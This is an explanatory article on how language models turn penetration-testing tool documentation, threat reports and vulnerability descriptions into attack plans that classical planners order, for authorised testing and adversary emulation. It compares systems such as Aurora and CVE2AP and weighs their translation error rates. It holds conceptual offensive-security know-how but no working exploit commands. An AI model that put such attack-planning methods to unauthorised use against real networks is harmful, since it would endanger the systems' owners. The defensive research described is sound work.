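# Generating attack plans from penetration-testing tool documentation with language models

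## What is an attack plan, and why start from tool documentation?

An attack plan is an ordered set of steps that could take an intruder from a first foothold in a network to a goal such as reading a protected document. Earlier steps create the conditions that later ones need. Attack planning, a field of computer security research, uses search programs to find these plans. Defenders use the results to find weak routes before an intruder does, or to rehearse an intrusion in a test network and see whether their alarms go off. In several recent systems, a language model reads the documentation of existing security tools and turns each documented function into a structured step. A separate planning program then joins the steps into an attack plan.

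Such plans serve two kinds of exercise. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Adversary emulation reproduces the known behaviour of real attackers in a test environment to check defences. In *Bounty Hunter*, Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze (2026) describe penetration tests as narrow in scope and focused on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas emulation covers the whole attack and also exercises the people who have to notice it. *AttackMate* (2026), which presents an emulation tool, emphasises the traces an attack leaves behind. Trainees in a cyber exercise search log data for suspicious events, and they learn more when those events resemble those a real intruder would cause.

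Emulating an attack by hand takes a lot of time and expertise, and a team can rarely repeat it exactly. MITRE, an American research organisation, runs a well-known public series in which experts reproduce the attacks of real groups so that security vendors can test their products. In *From Sands to Mansions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) count 17 attack chains, modelled on 15 groups, from eight years of that work.

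### Why a list of techniques is not a plan

MITRE also publishes ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' goals (tactics) and the ways they pursue them (techniques). In *Automated Adversary Emulation*, a 2018 MITRE paper, Miller, Alford and colleagues explain that ATT&CK's compilers worked from threat reports, which are published accounts of how a real attacker or group behaved. Every technique in ATT&CK is therefore one that real attackers have used or that professional testers know well. Varunsegar (2026), in *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques*, counts several hundred techniques and sub-techniques under 14 tactics, while Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues count 15 tactics.

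The catalogue records what attackers do but not, in a form a program could use, what must be true before they can do it. This matters for testing because many steps are significant only in combination with others. Wang, Li and colleagues give the example of compressing files, which is ordinary office behaviour unless someone has just gathered confidential data and then sends the compressed files out of the network. A tester who runs techniques one at a time can check the alarms that react to single events, but not a detection system that looks for connections between events. Running techniques in a fixed sequence does not solve this problem if the sequence has no logic. Wang, Li and colleagues mention scripts that gain higher privileges on a machine only to open its calculator.

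### Conditions, actions, a start and a goal

To supply the missing logic, security researchers turned to automated planning, an old branch of artificial intelligence. A planning problem has four parts, usually written (P, A, I, G). P is a set of conditions, each true or false at a given moment. A is a set of actions. I is the starting state, the conditions that are true at the start, and G is the goal, the conditions that should be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before someone can take it, and effects, the conditions it makes true or false.

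Let s be the set of conditions that currently hold. An action a is available when its preconditions are all in s, written pre(a) ⊆ s. Taking it produces the new state s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a), where add(a) is the set of conditions that a makes true and del(a) is the set it makes false. A plan is valid if every action is available when it is reached and the final state contains all the goal conditions G.

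A classical planner is a program that searches for such a sequence. It reads its input in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. *CVE2AP* (2026) describes the two parts of this input: a "domain" that defines the types of action, and a "problem" that gives the start and the goal for one case. Researchers can thus write the actions once and reuse them for many networks.

Suppose that Ana, a visitor, has to fetch a parcel from a shelf in a locked office. She starts in the lobby, where a key card for the office is at the front desk. The only goal condition is that Ana has the parcel. Someone has written down five actions.

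| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the card | Ana is in the lobby; the card is at the desk | Ana has the card; the card is no longer at the desk |
| Walk to the office | Ana is in the lobby | Ana is at the office door; she is no longer in the lobby |
| Unlock the door | Ana is at the office door; Ana has the card | The door is unlocked |
| Enter the office | Ana is at the office door; the door is unlocked | Ana is in the office; she is no longer at the door |
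| Pick up the parcel | Ana is in the office; the parcel is on the shelf | Ana has the parcel; the parcel is no longer on the shelf |

At the start, Ana can either collect the card or walk to the office. If she walks first, she reaches the door without a card, and since no action leads back to the lobby, the planner drops that branch. If she collects the card first, she can then walk to the office, unlock the door, enter, and pick up the parcel. The five actions can be ordered in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways, and only one gets Ana the parcel. The bare list of actions is like the catalogue of techniques, and the preconditions and effects determine which order works.

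Now suppose the lock accepts a card only after the desk clerk has activated it for the day, and the person who wrote the table did not know this. The planner returns the same five steps as before. The plan is valid because every precondition in the table holds at the right moment, but when Ana holds the card to the reader at the third step, the door stays shut. The planner cannot detect the mistake because it can check the plan only against the table. The repair is to add a precondition for unlocking ("the card is active") and an action in the lobby ("have the card activated"). The valid plan then has six steps.

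That is the difference between plan validity, which means that a plan is consistent with the stated preconditions and effects, and execution success, which means that the plan does what it should when someone runs it. A mistake in the table can also hide a plan that would work. If the table required Ana to be an employee to collect the card, when visitors may have one too, the planner would report that no plan exists, and the owner of the parcel might think it safe. Hoffmann (2015), a planning researcher, likewise warns in *Simulated Penetration Testing*, a survey of the field, that a security team cannot treat a network as proved safe because the model contains no attack on it.

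Varunsegar found a real case of Ana's problem in a small student study of 16 techniques on an isolated machine. An early version of the model treated holding a certain permission and being able to use it over a network as one condition. The resulting plan passed every validity check but was wrong in operation. The error came to light when the step was run twice with one system setting changed in between, because the step failed the first time and worked the second. One technique in 16 is far too few to show how common such errors are, but it does show that they can go undetected until the step is run.

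Many attack models also simplify effects by leaving out everything that stops being true, so the attacker only ever gains things. Ana would then be in the lobby and at the office door at once, and the planner would accept a plan in which she walks to the door first and collects the card afterwards. Hoffmann considers the simplification mostly harmless for attacks, since an intruder who has learned a password does not usually lose it again, and Miller and colleagues make it too. It is still an assumption about the world that the planner cannot check.

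### Planners before language models

The first computer models of multi-step intrusions were attack graphs, which appeared in the late 1990s. Many early versions mapped every state an attacker could reach, and such maps grow exponentially with the number of machines and actions. A 2005 review found that most of the methods could handle only networks of fewer than 20 machines. A planner avoids this problem because it builds only the parts of the map it searches.

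Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005) brought the problem to the planning community in *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*. They studied malicious insiders, employees who may walk into a colleague's room as well as misuse a computer, so their model included people, rooms, doors, locks and keys alongside files and firewalls. It had 56 actions and 124 types of condition, and a typical case used 200 to 300 facts. The planner found plans of twenty to fifty steps, usually in less than a second.

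The next step was to connect a planner to a tool that could carry out the plan. Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013) describe how they did this in *Attack Planning in the Real World*, using the commercial penetration-testing product of their employer, Core Security, in work that dates from 2010. Their model had up to 1,800 actions, most of which represented an exploit (a program that takes advantage of one particular flaw) on one particular operating system. The planner took 25 seconds to produce a valid plan for a simulated network of 480 machines. They note that a valid plan can still fail, because even well-tested exploits sometimes fail when launched and the plan reaches its goal only "if all the actions are successful". They also recognized the danger in Ana's card, writing that if an exploit's requirements are inaccurate in the model, the planner will produce plans that nobody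 can execute on a real network. Core Security added the method to its product in 2010, and according to Hoffmann, who advised on it, its main practical use was to show security staff which parts of a large network to look at first.

### Knowing the network, or acting to learn about it

All of these planners start from a complete description of the network. A real intruder doesn't have one, and often a tester doesn't either. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) lists several problems testers face: misleading tool output, targets that stop responding, missing information, and wrong assumptions about the target that they have not yet disproved. Core Security dealt with incomplete information by scanning the whole network first and giving the planner the most plausible description. This takes time and generates network traffic, and some of the description will still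 be wrong.

Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013) built the uncertainty into the model in *POMDPs Make Better Hackers*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, assigns a probability to each state the world might be in instead of assuming that the state is known. The planner updates these probabilities using the observation each action returns. It treats gathering information as an ordinary action, chosen when the information is valuable enough to justify it.

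Their running example shows the effect. Success earns 100 points and each attempt deducts 10. One method of attack has about a 20% chance of working, so the expected value of trying it is 100 × 0.2 − 10 = 10 points, and the planner tries it. But if a different method has already failed, that failure suggests that the machine has a protection that would stop both. The chance drops to about 5%, the expected value falls to 100 × 0.05 − 10 = −5 points, and the planner drops the method. A classical planner can't adjust to the failure in this way because it fixes its whole sequence in advance.

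The number of states in the full model grows exponentially with the number of machines. If each machine can have any of C configurations, M machines have C to the power M joint states. With ten configurations each, three machines have a thousand states and ten machines have ten billion. Sarraute and colleagues therefore solved the full model only for one machine at a time and combined the answers. In simulated cases small enough to compare with the exact solution, this approximation reduced plan quality by about 2% on average and 14% at worst. With roughly 100 machines and 100 exploits, it still finished in under 37 seconds. Their work did not settle where the probabilities should come from. Hoffmann, one of Sarraute's two co-authors, called that question "still wide open" in 2015, and Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*,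 still list such probabilities as hard to obtain in practice. Shmaryahu, Shani and colleagues (2017), in *Partially Observable Contingent Planning for Penetration Testing*, looked for a middle way, using a plan with a branch for each thing the attacker might observe.

Miller and colleagues at MITRE thought that even a plan with branches requires knowing too much in advance. A planner can prepare for a particular weakness being present or absent, but some steps have results that nobody can list beforehand. Ana can plan for the card working or not working, but not for the contents of a drawer of unlabelled keys, some of which open rooms she has never heard of. Miller and colleagues call this "unbounded uncertainty" and conclude that an automated attacker has to alternate between planning and acting. Caldera, their emulation platform, works out which actions are available now, builds a set of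 short plans and scores them. It carries out only the first action of the best plan, looks at what happened and starts again. The score divides the reward of each action by its place in the plan, so a reward of 6 counts as 6 at the first step and as 2 at the third.

The evidence for Caldera's method was thin at the time. Its developers reported that it fully compromised their laboratory networks, but they had run no rigorous trials and found that the search grew unmanageable as plans became longer. Wang, Shi and colleagues point out that a classical planner will find a valid sequence if one exists, and that every step follows from the stated conditions, however long the sequence is. Caldera, which learns as it goes, looks only a few steps ahead and offers no such guarantee. Reinstadler (2021), in *AI attack planning for emulated networks*, a master's thesis at MIT, built one planner of each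 kind and described the one that learns as it goes as more complex and more realistic.

Which kind is appropriate depends on the purpose of the exercise, but researchers use the word "emulation" differently. Miller and colleagues want emulation to work without a map of the network, because defenders rarely have an accurate one. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues agree, and consider planners that fix everything in advance inappropriate for emulation. Wang, Li and colleagues use the word for building and running attacks in a known environment, and leave the exploration of unknown systems to penetration testing. This second usage is also reasonable. Someone testing whether an intrusion detector notices a realistic attack can build the test network and give the planner a full list of what it contains. But success in that test is no evidence that the same system could find its way through a network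 it had never seen.

### The work of writing the actions

Both kinds of planner need the table of actions, and for a long time people had to write it. Boddy and colleagues found detailed models "labor-intensive to construct and maintain" and soon out of date, since even a minor change to a network meant extensive rework. Coarse models were easier to build but useless, because the planner would propose that the attacker take control of the server and then read the secret document. They chose an intermediate level of detail with help from experts in the American intelligence community, who judged the resulting model about ten times too small for real use. Reinstadler's two planners also relied on a knowledge base built specially for them. As recently as 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues described the leading automated attack planner as covering about 30 actions.

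Lucangeli Obes and colleagues avoided some of this labour by using a program to generate the 1,800 actions from the requirements and results recorded for each exploit in the Core Security product. They could do this because one company's tool already held the knowledge in its own structured format. Elsewhere, that knowledge mostly exists as prose. Wang, Li and colleagues note that the procedures in ATT&CK are free text that does not spell out preconditions or effects. A threat report is even less like a planning action, because it describes what an attacker did and seldom gives enough detail for anyone to repeat it.

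Tool documentation is a better place to start. Each entry describes a function that a tester can actually run, so it maps naturally to one planning action, and it usually includes at least some of what the function needs and produces. But these descriptions are loose, because they are written for readers who already know the field. Similarly, the handbook for Ana's building might say that cards are available at the front desk but not that they must be activated, because every employee knows that. Before a planner can use such descriptions, someone has to add the missing details for thousands of entries, across tools that are documented in different ways. Wang, Shi and colleagues name the automatic extraction of this kind of structured knowledge as one of two open directions for the field. Aurora, the system in *From Sands to Mansions*, takes this direction. It uses a language model to write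 the preconditions and effects, and a classical planner to order the steps.

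## How does documentation become a planned sequence?

Wang, Li and colleagues at Northwestern University in the United States and Zhejiang University in China built Aurora because researchers have few recent attacks to test defences on and keep reusing outdated benchmarks. They posted the first version of their paper in July 2024, and the International Conference on Applied Cryptography and Network Security (ACNS) accepted it for 2026. Aurora takes the documentation of attack tools, a threat report and a description of the target, and produces an attack plan, a script to run it, and a test network of virtual machines to run it on.

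Aurora first converts each documented function into a planning action and stores it in a library that is reused for every later plan. A language model also reads the threat report and picks out the ATT&CK techniques that the real attacker used. A classical planner then searches the library for a sequence that reaches the goal, preferring steps that match the report. In the final version of the paper, the library holds 5,555 actions from five tools, about three times the 1,800 that Lucangeli Obes and colleagues generated from one company's product. The evaluation draws on 250 threat reports.

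### One list of conditions for every tool

The documentation for the five tools uses different words for the same thing, and a planner compares words literally. The test pre(a) ⊆ s succeeds only if every condition in pre(a) also appears in s, in the same words. Suppose three departments each wrote part of the handbook for Ana's building.

| Handbook entry | Label in free wording | Label from a fixed list |
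|---|---|---|
| Reception: visitors may borrow a pass | Effect: visitor has a pass | Effect: Ana has the card |
| Facilities: the door opens to any valid badge | Precondition: badge in hand | Precondition: Ana has the card |
| Post room: parcels go to card holders only | Precondition: person is a card holder | Precondition: Ana has the card |

A human reader can tell that the pass, the badge and the card are the same object. But with the free labels, nothing connects borrowing a pass to opening a door, so the planner finds no way for Ana to get her parcel. With the fixed list, the planner can connect these steps, even though none of the three departments mentioned the others.

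Aurora's developers drew up a fixed list of conditions in advance. The language model reads a function's description and chooses from the list the conditions the function requires and those it brings about. Hand-written rules do part of this extraction, so not all of the 5,555 actions are evidence of how well a language model reads.

With a shared list, each function needs to be read only once, including any added later. Otherwise, someone would have to check every ordered pair of functions to see whether one makes the other possible, and 5,555 functions form about 31 million such pairs (5,555 × 5,554). The list also allows a plan to move from one tool to another when neither tool's documentation mentions the other.

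### What the list leaves out

Aurora drops functions that do not fit the list. The figure of 5,555 counts only those that remain, and Wang, Li and colleagues do not report how many were dropped, so readers cannot tell what share of the five tools the library covers. The figure is also not a count of different attack methods, since two tools may each have a function for the same job.

A loss is harder to notice when a function only seems to fit. Suppose the list includes "Ana has the card" but has no condition for whether the card is active. The clerk's action of activating a card is then dropped from the library, because no condition on the list can express its effect. The door action is kept if whoever labels it overlooks the word "valid" in the handbook. It enters the library with a requirement missing, and the planner again sends Ana to a door that will not open. The filter catches only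 functions that obviously don't fit, so it would have missed Varunsegar's mistake about permissions, in which one condition stood for two different things.

A longer list can cause the same problem, because the documentation may not be detailed enough to settle each added distinction. If the list separated active cards from inactive ones, "visitors may borrow a pass" would leave the reader guessing which kind reception hands out. A wrong guess would break the connection between the pass and the door, as different wording did. Boddy and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they chose how much detail to include in their model of an office. Aurora's developers make this choice once, for all five tools, when they write the list.

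### Why a planner does the ordering

The model could write the whole sequence itself, and some systems work that way. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares one such system with ten of Aurora's published plans, which average about 25 steps. A library of 5,555 actions allows 5,555 to the power 25 sequences of that length, a number with 94 digits, and hardly any of them make sense. A classical planner skips most of them because it considers only the actions whose preconditions hold at each point, and it updates the conditions exactly after each action. A language model writing the sequence in one go has to track the same conditions without any such procedure, so at step 20 it must still account correctly for what step 3 changed.

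A language model reading loosely worded prose can usually work out that a badge is a card, which a planner cannot do. Aurora therefore uses the model to interpret ambiguous input and the planner where the answer follows strictly from the conditions.

With this division, the model reads the documentation once, and each new goal or target requires only another search. If a plan is wrong, the operator can trace the fault to an entry in the library or to the description of the target, and the correction carries over to every later plan. But a wrong label also affects every plan that uses the action, because the planner treats it as correct.

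### How a threat report affects the choice of plan

With thousands of actions available, one goal often has many valid plans. Without other guidance, a planner tends to return a short plan, which may look nothing like a real intruder's attack. Aurora uses threat reports to choose among the valid plans. Steps that match techniques in the report earn a reward, and the planner looks for a plan with a high total reward.

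As an example with invented numbers, suppose Ana can reach the office in her building by the stairs in five steps or by the lift in six. Each step subtracts 1 point, so the planner prefers the stairs, at −5, to the lift, at −6. Now someone supplies a report about an earlier visitor who took the lift, and the planner adds 3 points for any step that matches it. One step of the lift plan matches, so that plan now scores 3 − 6 = −3 and the planner prefers it, although it is longer. If the lift is out of order, no valid plan includes it, so Ana takes the stairs regardless of the report.

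A report can thus change which valid plan the planner picks, but it cannot make an invalid plan valid. Aurora's plans are therefore new sequences, built from available tools, that partly follow what a particular attacker did, rather than reconstructions of the attacks in the reports. In the ten plans that Choi and colleagues examined, the average plan contained about a quarter of the techniques named in its report. The others may be missing because the library has no matching function, the target does not meet the conditions, or the model misread the report. A new but coherent sequence may be enough for testing whether a detector can connect related events. A team that wants to rehearse against one named group would need to check how much of that group's behaviour is left in the plan.

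### A target described in advance

The most important assumption is about the starting state. Wang, Li and colleagues assume that Aurora's user already knows the target environment and can describe it to the planner, which is consistent with their use of the word "emulation".

A penetration tester usually starts with a network and looks for a way in. Aurora's software also lets a user start with a finished plan and load the virtual machines that go with it, which are prepared beforehand with the weaknesses the plan needs. If the plan runs successfully, that is evidence that the model labelled those actions correctly. Because the network was set up to meet the conditions in the starting state, the run does not show how often real networks meet them.

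Wang, Shi and colleagues, a team with the same lead author, take up unknown targets in CheckMate, a separate system for penetration testing.

### How the claims changed

The first version of the Aurora paper made stronger claims about automation than the last. Its title in July 2024 was *From Sands to Mansions: Enabling Automatic Full-Life-Cycle Cyberattack Construction with LLM*, and it presented a little over 20 attacks as built by Aurora without human intervention. The later title replaces "Enabling Automatic" with "Towards Automated" and mentions classical planning before language models. The developers now say the scripts run semi-automatically. Choi and colleagues likewise note that the scripts may stop at marked points so that a person can do a step by hand.

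The two teams disagree about what Aurora does when a step fails. Choi and colleagues report that it goes on to the next step, while the final version of Wang, Li and colleagues' paper describes planning again. Choi and colleagues tested the scripts that Aurora's developers had released, so both accounts may be right, but about different software.

The paper's evaluation uses 250 threat reports, while the developers advertise a public dataset of more than 1,000 attack chains. These figures need not conflict, since a planner can produce several plans from one report, but neither is the number of plans that worked.

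### Two designs with a different division of labour

Choi and colleagues' system plans with a language model alone, without a library of actions or a separate planner. It starts from a threat report and a security operator's description of the test environment. The model lists the attacker's goals from the report, leaving out details specific to the original victim. Using this list and the description, it writes one or more steps for each goal, notes which steps depend on which, and puts them in order. Caldera carries out the steps, and the model rewrites any that fail, in up to three rounds. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, preparing a plan took a little over three minutes and cost about 35 cents on average. No separate program checks the order before the run, so a forgotten precondition is discovered only when something fails. The model also has to write each command itself, whereas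 Aurora takes commands from its library. Its first drafts failed more often than Aurora's plans, but rewriting made up the difference. Here too, the target is known in advance in some detail. One published description includes a working login and the location of the files that the attacker is to copy. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to prepare both the environment and its description.

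*CVE2AP* starts from a much shorter text, the public description of a single software flaw in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. It produces a formal attack path in PDDL that runs from the exposed flaw to one of six standard kinds of harm, such as putting a service out of action. Aurora also uses PDDL and a classical planner, but the planner does much less in *CVE2AP*. The language model writes the actions and most of the conditions anew for each flaw. A program then derives a starting state and a goal from the model's output, and the planner checks the notation and whether any plan exists. If the planner finds an error, the model receives the error message and has up to three more attempts. Passing this check shows only that the path is internally consistent. A well-formed account of a nonexistent flaw would also pass, so the researchers separately judge whether each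 path is faithful to the real flaw. They tested the method on 21 flaws, each with an expert-written reference path, and assessed the results without running them against any system. Each path covers only one flaw, and the researchers leave chains of several flaws to future work.

| | From tool documentation (with threat reports) | From a threat report | From a vulnerability description |
|---|---|---|---|
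| Who writes the actions | Language model and rules, once for all plans | Language model, for each report | Language model, for each flaw |
| Who chooses the conditions | Developers, in a fixed list | Language model, with no formal list | Mostly the language model |
| Who decides the order | Classical planner | Language model | Language model designs the path; planner confirms that a plan exists |
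| What people supply about the target | Full description | Full description | Nothing beyond the flaw's description |
| What comes out | Plan, script and matching test network | Plan that Caldera can run | Formal model for analysis |

Much of the difference between these designs comes from what each kind of text leaves out. Tool documentation describes what a person can do but gives no reason to do one thing before another. Threat reports give the order and purpose of an attack's steps, but their level of detail varies widely. The 11 Korean government reports that Choi and colleagues used for their main evaluation average about 30,800 words and often include the attacker's actual commands. Aurora's reports average about 5,600 words. When Choi and colleagues gave their system ten of those shorter reports, the share of its steps that worked at the first attempt was less than half the share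 with the Korean reports. They think the missing detail is the likely cause, although the test environment also differed.

Aurora depends less on the quality of a report, because a vague one only weakens the planner's preferences and does not change the library. For the same reason, it is slower to incorporate new attack methods. Choi and colleagues' system can include a new method in a plan as soon as someone publishes a good report on it, while Aurora cannot do so until one of the tools has a function for the method and the fixed list has the conditions to describe that function.

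## How accurately do language models translate the text?

In Aurora, a wrong label on an action affects every plan that uses it, so the plans depend on how accurately the language model translates the text. Researchers check whether a translation uses correct notation, whether a planner can find a plan with it, whether it agrees with what an expert would have written, and whether it is true of real systems.

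Suppose a language model translates the handbook for Ana's building. A notation error, such as a missing bracket, stops the planner from reading the file. If the translation omits that reception hands out cards, the planner can read the file but cannot find a plan for reaching the parcel. If it says that anyone can walk through the office door, the planner can find a plan, and only a person who compares the translation with the handbook will notice the mistake. If the handbook leaves out that cards need activating, a translation can be faithful to every sentence and Ana's card may still not open the door.

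A program can check the output's notation and search for a plan almost instantly. An expert has to spend time comparing the output with the text, and testing whether the output is true requires a working machine.

In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) reported several of these results separately for harmless tasks, such as stacking blocks. The models received a correct set of actions and had to write only the starting state and the goal, in up to three attempts. A language model checked each output against the original text, and a program compared it with a reference version.

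| Tasks | Model | Correct notation | Plan found | Critic approves | Matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple puzzles | GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 65% | 62% | 27% |
| Simple puzzles | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tasks with durations or quantities | GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 55% | 52% | 0% |
| Tasks with durations or quantities | GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 7% |

Anthropic's Opus 4.7, the stronger model, matched the reference on all of the simple puzzles and 25% of the harder tasks. On the puzzles, the program accepted any translation with the same meaning as the reference. On the harder tasks it could only compare structure, so it marked correct translations as wrong if they were structured differently. At least 7% of GPT-5.5's translations of the harder tasks were therefore correct, and the true share may be far higher.

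A higher score on one test can also come with a lower score on another. In a set of 60 delivery and satellite tasks, GPT-4.1 mini revised the translations that had failed a check. The number that passed every check rose from 24 to 25, but the number that matched the reference fell from 40 to 34.

### Comparing Aurora's actions with an expert's reading

Aurora's task is harder than the one in that study because its model must supply the preconditions and effects of the actions themselves. Wang, Li and colleagues had two experts from their team check a sample of 150 actions. The experts judged the preconditions exactly right for 93% and the effects exactly right for 86%. Without Aurora's usual guided procedure, 58% of actions had errors.

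An action is correct only if its preconditions and effects are both correct. In the sample, 7% of actions had wrong preconditions and 14% had wrong effects. The share with at least one mistake is therefore between 14%, if every action with wrong preconditions also had wrong effects, and 21%, if no action had both faults. So 79% to 86% of the sampled actions were fully correct. At the same rates, roughly 780 to 1,170 of the 5,555 actions in the whole library would have at least one mistake.

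With a sample of 150, each figure has a margin of error of about four to six percentage points. The checkers also wrote the paper and knew how they meant the fixed list of conditions to work, so an outside expert might have disagreed with the labels more often.

What an error does to a plan depends on whether the model left something out or added something.

| | Left out | Added wrongly |
|---|---|---|
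| Precondition | The door needs no card. The planner returns a plan that fails. | Only employees may collect a card. The planner misses a plan that would work. |
| Effect (something becomes true) | Collecting the card does not give Ana the card. The planner misses a plan that would work. | Walking to the door also unlocks it. The planner returns a plan that fails. |

Anyone who runs a failing plan will find out that something is wrong, but a plan missing from the library can go unnoticed indefinitely because there is nothing to run.

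Omissions seem to be the most common fault. *Text2World* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gave 16 language models short descriptions of 101 planning settings and asked them to write the actions, a task close to Aurora's. Most of the errors were missing preconditions or effects. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored below 60% on both when it could not correct its output. Those models are now out of date, and the descriptions deliberately left out conditions that the models had to infer, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. But tool documentation has similar gaps, which can lead to the same kind of error.

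A model can also produce a translation when the target vocabulary cannot express the text. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals, many of them for video games. The vocabulary could express only 45 of the goals, and the correct answer for the other 45 was to say that it could not. The models were right on 92% to 96% of the goals, but each one produced a formal goal for two to four of the 45 that could not be expressed. Only one of the 540 answers contained a notation error, so checking the notation would have caught almost none of these mistakes. Aurora's model has to make the same decision whenever a function does not fit the fixed list.

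### What the error rate means for a whole plan

A plan depends on all of its steps, so a mistake in one action in five or seven can leave most plans with at least one error. If errors occur independently and each action is fully correct with probability p, a plan of n steps contains no errors with probability pⁿ. For ten steps, between 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 9% and 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 22% of plans would be free of errors. For 25 steps, the average length of the Aurora plans that Choi and colleagues examined, the range falls to between 0.3% and 2.3%.

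These figures illustrate how errors add up, but they do not predict how many plans will work, because many errors make no difference to a particular plan. If the model omits the condition that the building must be open, Ana's plan still works when she arrives at noon, because the building is open then. A test network set up for a plan may likewise already meet a condition that the model left out.

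Errors are also unlikely to be independent. A model that misunderstands how one tool's documentation uses a word may repeat the mistake in dozens of that tool's actions. Some plans would then contain many errors and others none, so more plans would be error-free than the formula predicts.

The way the planner selects actions has the opposite effect. It favors actions that look easier, and an action with a missing precondition looks easier than it is. If the handbook offers Ana two doors, and the model omits the card that one of them needs, the planner will tend to send her to that one. A library with few such errors could therefore still produce many plans that contain an error.

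Even a perfect translation can produce a plan that fails, because well-tested exploits sometimes fail when launched. The success rate of plans therefore has to be measured by running them.

### When a language model is the judge

Expert checking is slow, so some researchers give the job to another language model. The evaluation of *CVE2AP*, the system that writes a formal attack path from the description of a single software flaw, shows how much the choice of test can matter. The researchers tried six models on 21 flaws, with 12 versions of the set-up, which makes 252 paths for each model. GPT-5.5 did best:

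| Test | Average for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| Correct notation | 86.9% |
| A plan exists | 78.6% |
| A language-model judge approves | 93.1% |
| A similarity measure accepts | 53.8% |

DeepSeek-R1 judged whether a path was faithful to the flaw by comparing it with the flaw's public description and with a path written by an expert. The similarity measure made the same comparisons more crudely. It used a model to turn each text into a long list of numbers, then checked how close the lists were.

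The judge approved more paths than the planner could solve. Of the 252 paths, 219 had correct notation, 198 had a plan, and the judge approved about 235. If these counts all cover the same paths, at least 37 of the approved paths had no plan.

Approving an unsolvable path is not necessarily a mistake, because the path can describe a flaw correctly and still contain a misplaced bracket. Notation errors account for 33 of the unsolvable paths, so they could explain nearly all of the 37 approvals. The remaining four or so approvals are harder to defend. Those paths were well formed, but the attack could not reach its goal under the paths' own stated conditions, and a complete chain of steps was one of the qualities the researchers were looking for. A high approval rate is therefore stronger evidence that the paths read as plausible accounts of the flaws than that each step makes the next one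 possible.

The judge, DeepSeek-R1, approved only somewhat more than a fifth of the paths for Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, although the planner found a plan for about a third. It could evidently tell poor output from good, but evidence from harmless tasks suggests that it may not reliably tell good output from output that only looks good.

Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had approved 12 translations, three of them unfaithful, and rejected 12, eight of them faithful. Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Since the critic approved half of the translations, chance would give 50% agreement, and kappa is (13/24 − 1/2) ÷ (1 − 1/2) ≈ 0.08. Hu and colleagues had people and a language model separately check generated planning actions for errors, and found a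 kappa of 0.10 between them.

Both results come from small checks that used models weaker than the best available now. A stronger judge may well do better. DeepSeek-R1, the judge behind the 93.1% figure, dates from early 2025 and is older than the model whose work it judged, so that figure does not reflect recent progress.

The 53.8% from the similarity measure is no more trustworthy. A measure of this kind may rate "Ana has the card" and "Ana does not have the card" as similar because they share most of their words. It may also reject a correct path because the expert used different terms or divided the attack into different steps. The gap of 39 percentage points between the two measures leaves the share of faithful paths very uncertain.

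Measures that compare only the structure of a plan have a similar weakness, because a plan can keep its structure while its content changes. *Graph-Based Structural Evaluation of LLM-Translated Adversary Emulation Procedures* (Elmisery, July 2026) examined a 29-step emulation plan that a language model had adapted from Windows to Linux. The techniques and tactics had the same structure in both versions and scored a perfect 1.000, but technical realism scored 0.43, far below the required 0.990. Some steps had changed purpose, and one way of getting into a network had become a way of sending data out. The study covered a single plan, and the model was adapting an existing attack rather than reading documentation, so the scores do not carry over to Aurora.

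### Checking the translation on a working machine

Varunsegar's student study compared the translations with records of what happened when the techniques ran, as well as with the source text. The language model, mostly GPT-4.1, proposed 808 conditions for 16 techniques. A program checked these against the source files, and Varunsegar settled the doubtful cases by hand. This led to 89 corrections, a rate of about 11%.

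That rate isn't directly comparable with Aurora's 14% to 21%, because Varunsegar counted single conditions and Wang, Li and colleagues counted whole actions. If 11% of conditions were wrong, independently of one another, an action with two conditions would contain an error 21% of the time (1 − 0.89²), and an action with four conditions 37% of the time. The model in Varunsegar's study also had records of the test runs in addition to the documentation. Its translations were less reliable when a record showed an early success followed by a failure.

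Some of the mistakes were already in the source files. The field that states whether a test needs administrator rights was unreliable for two techniques. For one of them, tests failed because they lacked rights that the file listed as unnecessary. A model that copied this field accurately would match any expert's reading of the file, but would still give the planner a false precondition.

The clearest case is the permission mistake in Varunsegar's early model, which did not distinguish having administrator rights from being able to use them over a network. Nothing looked wrong until Varunsegar ran the step under both settings, because the notation was correct, a plan existed, and an informed reader could easily have written the same label.

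Varunsegar's main experiment does not show whether a more detailed vocabulary would prevent such mistakes. It compares Aurora's vocabulary, which sorts conditions into nine categories, with a simpler one that has five. The planner found plans for 13 of the 16 techniques (81.3%) with either vocabulary. But Varunsegar produced the nine-category version by relabeling the existing conditions, without changing the conditions themselves or the actions that used them.

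In the example of Ana's building, the relabelling is like filing "Ana has the card" under "objects" instead of "building contents". The planner doesn't use the category, so it must return the same plans. Varunsegar notes this and treats the identical results as a check that the relabelling introduced no mistakes.

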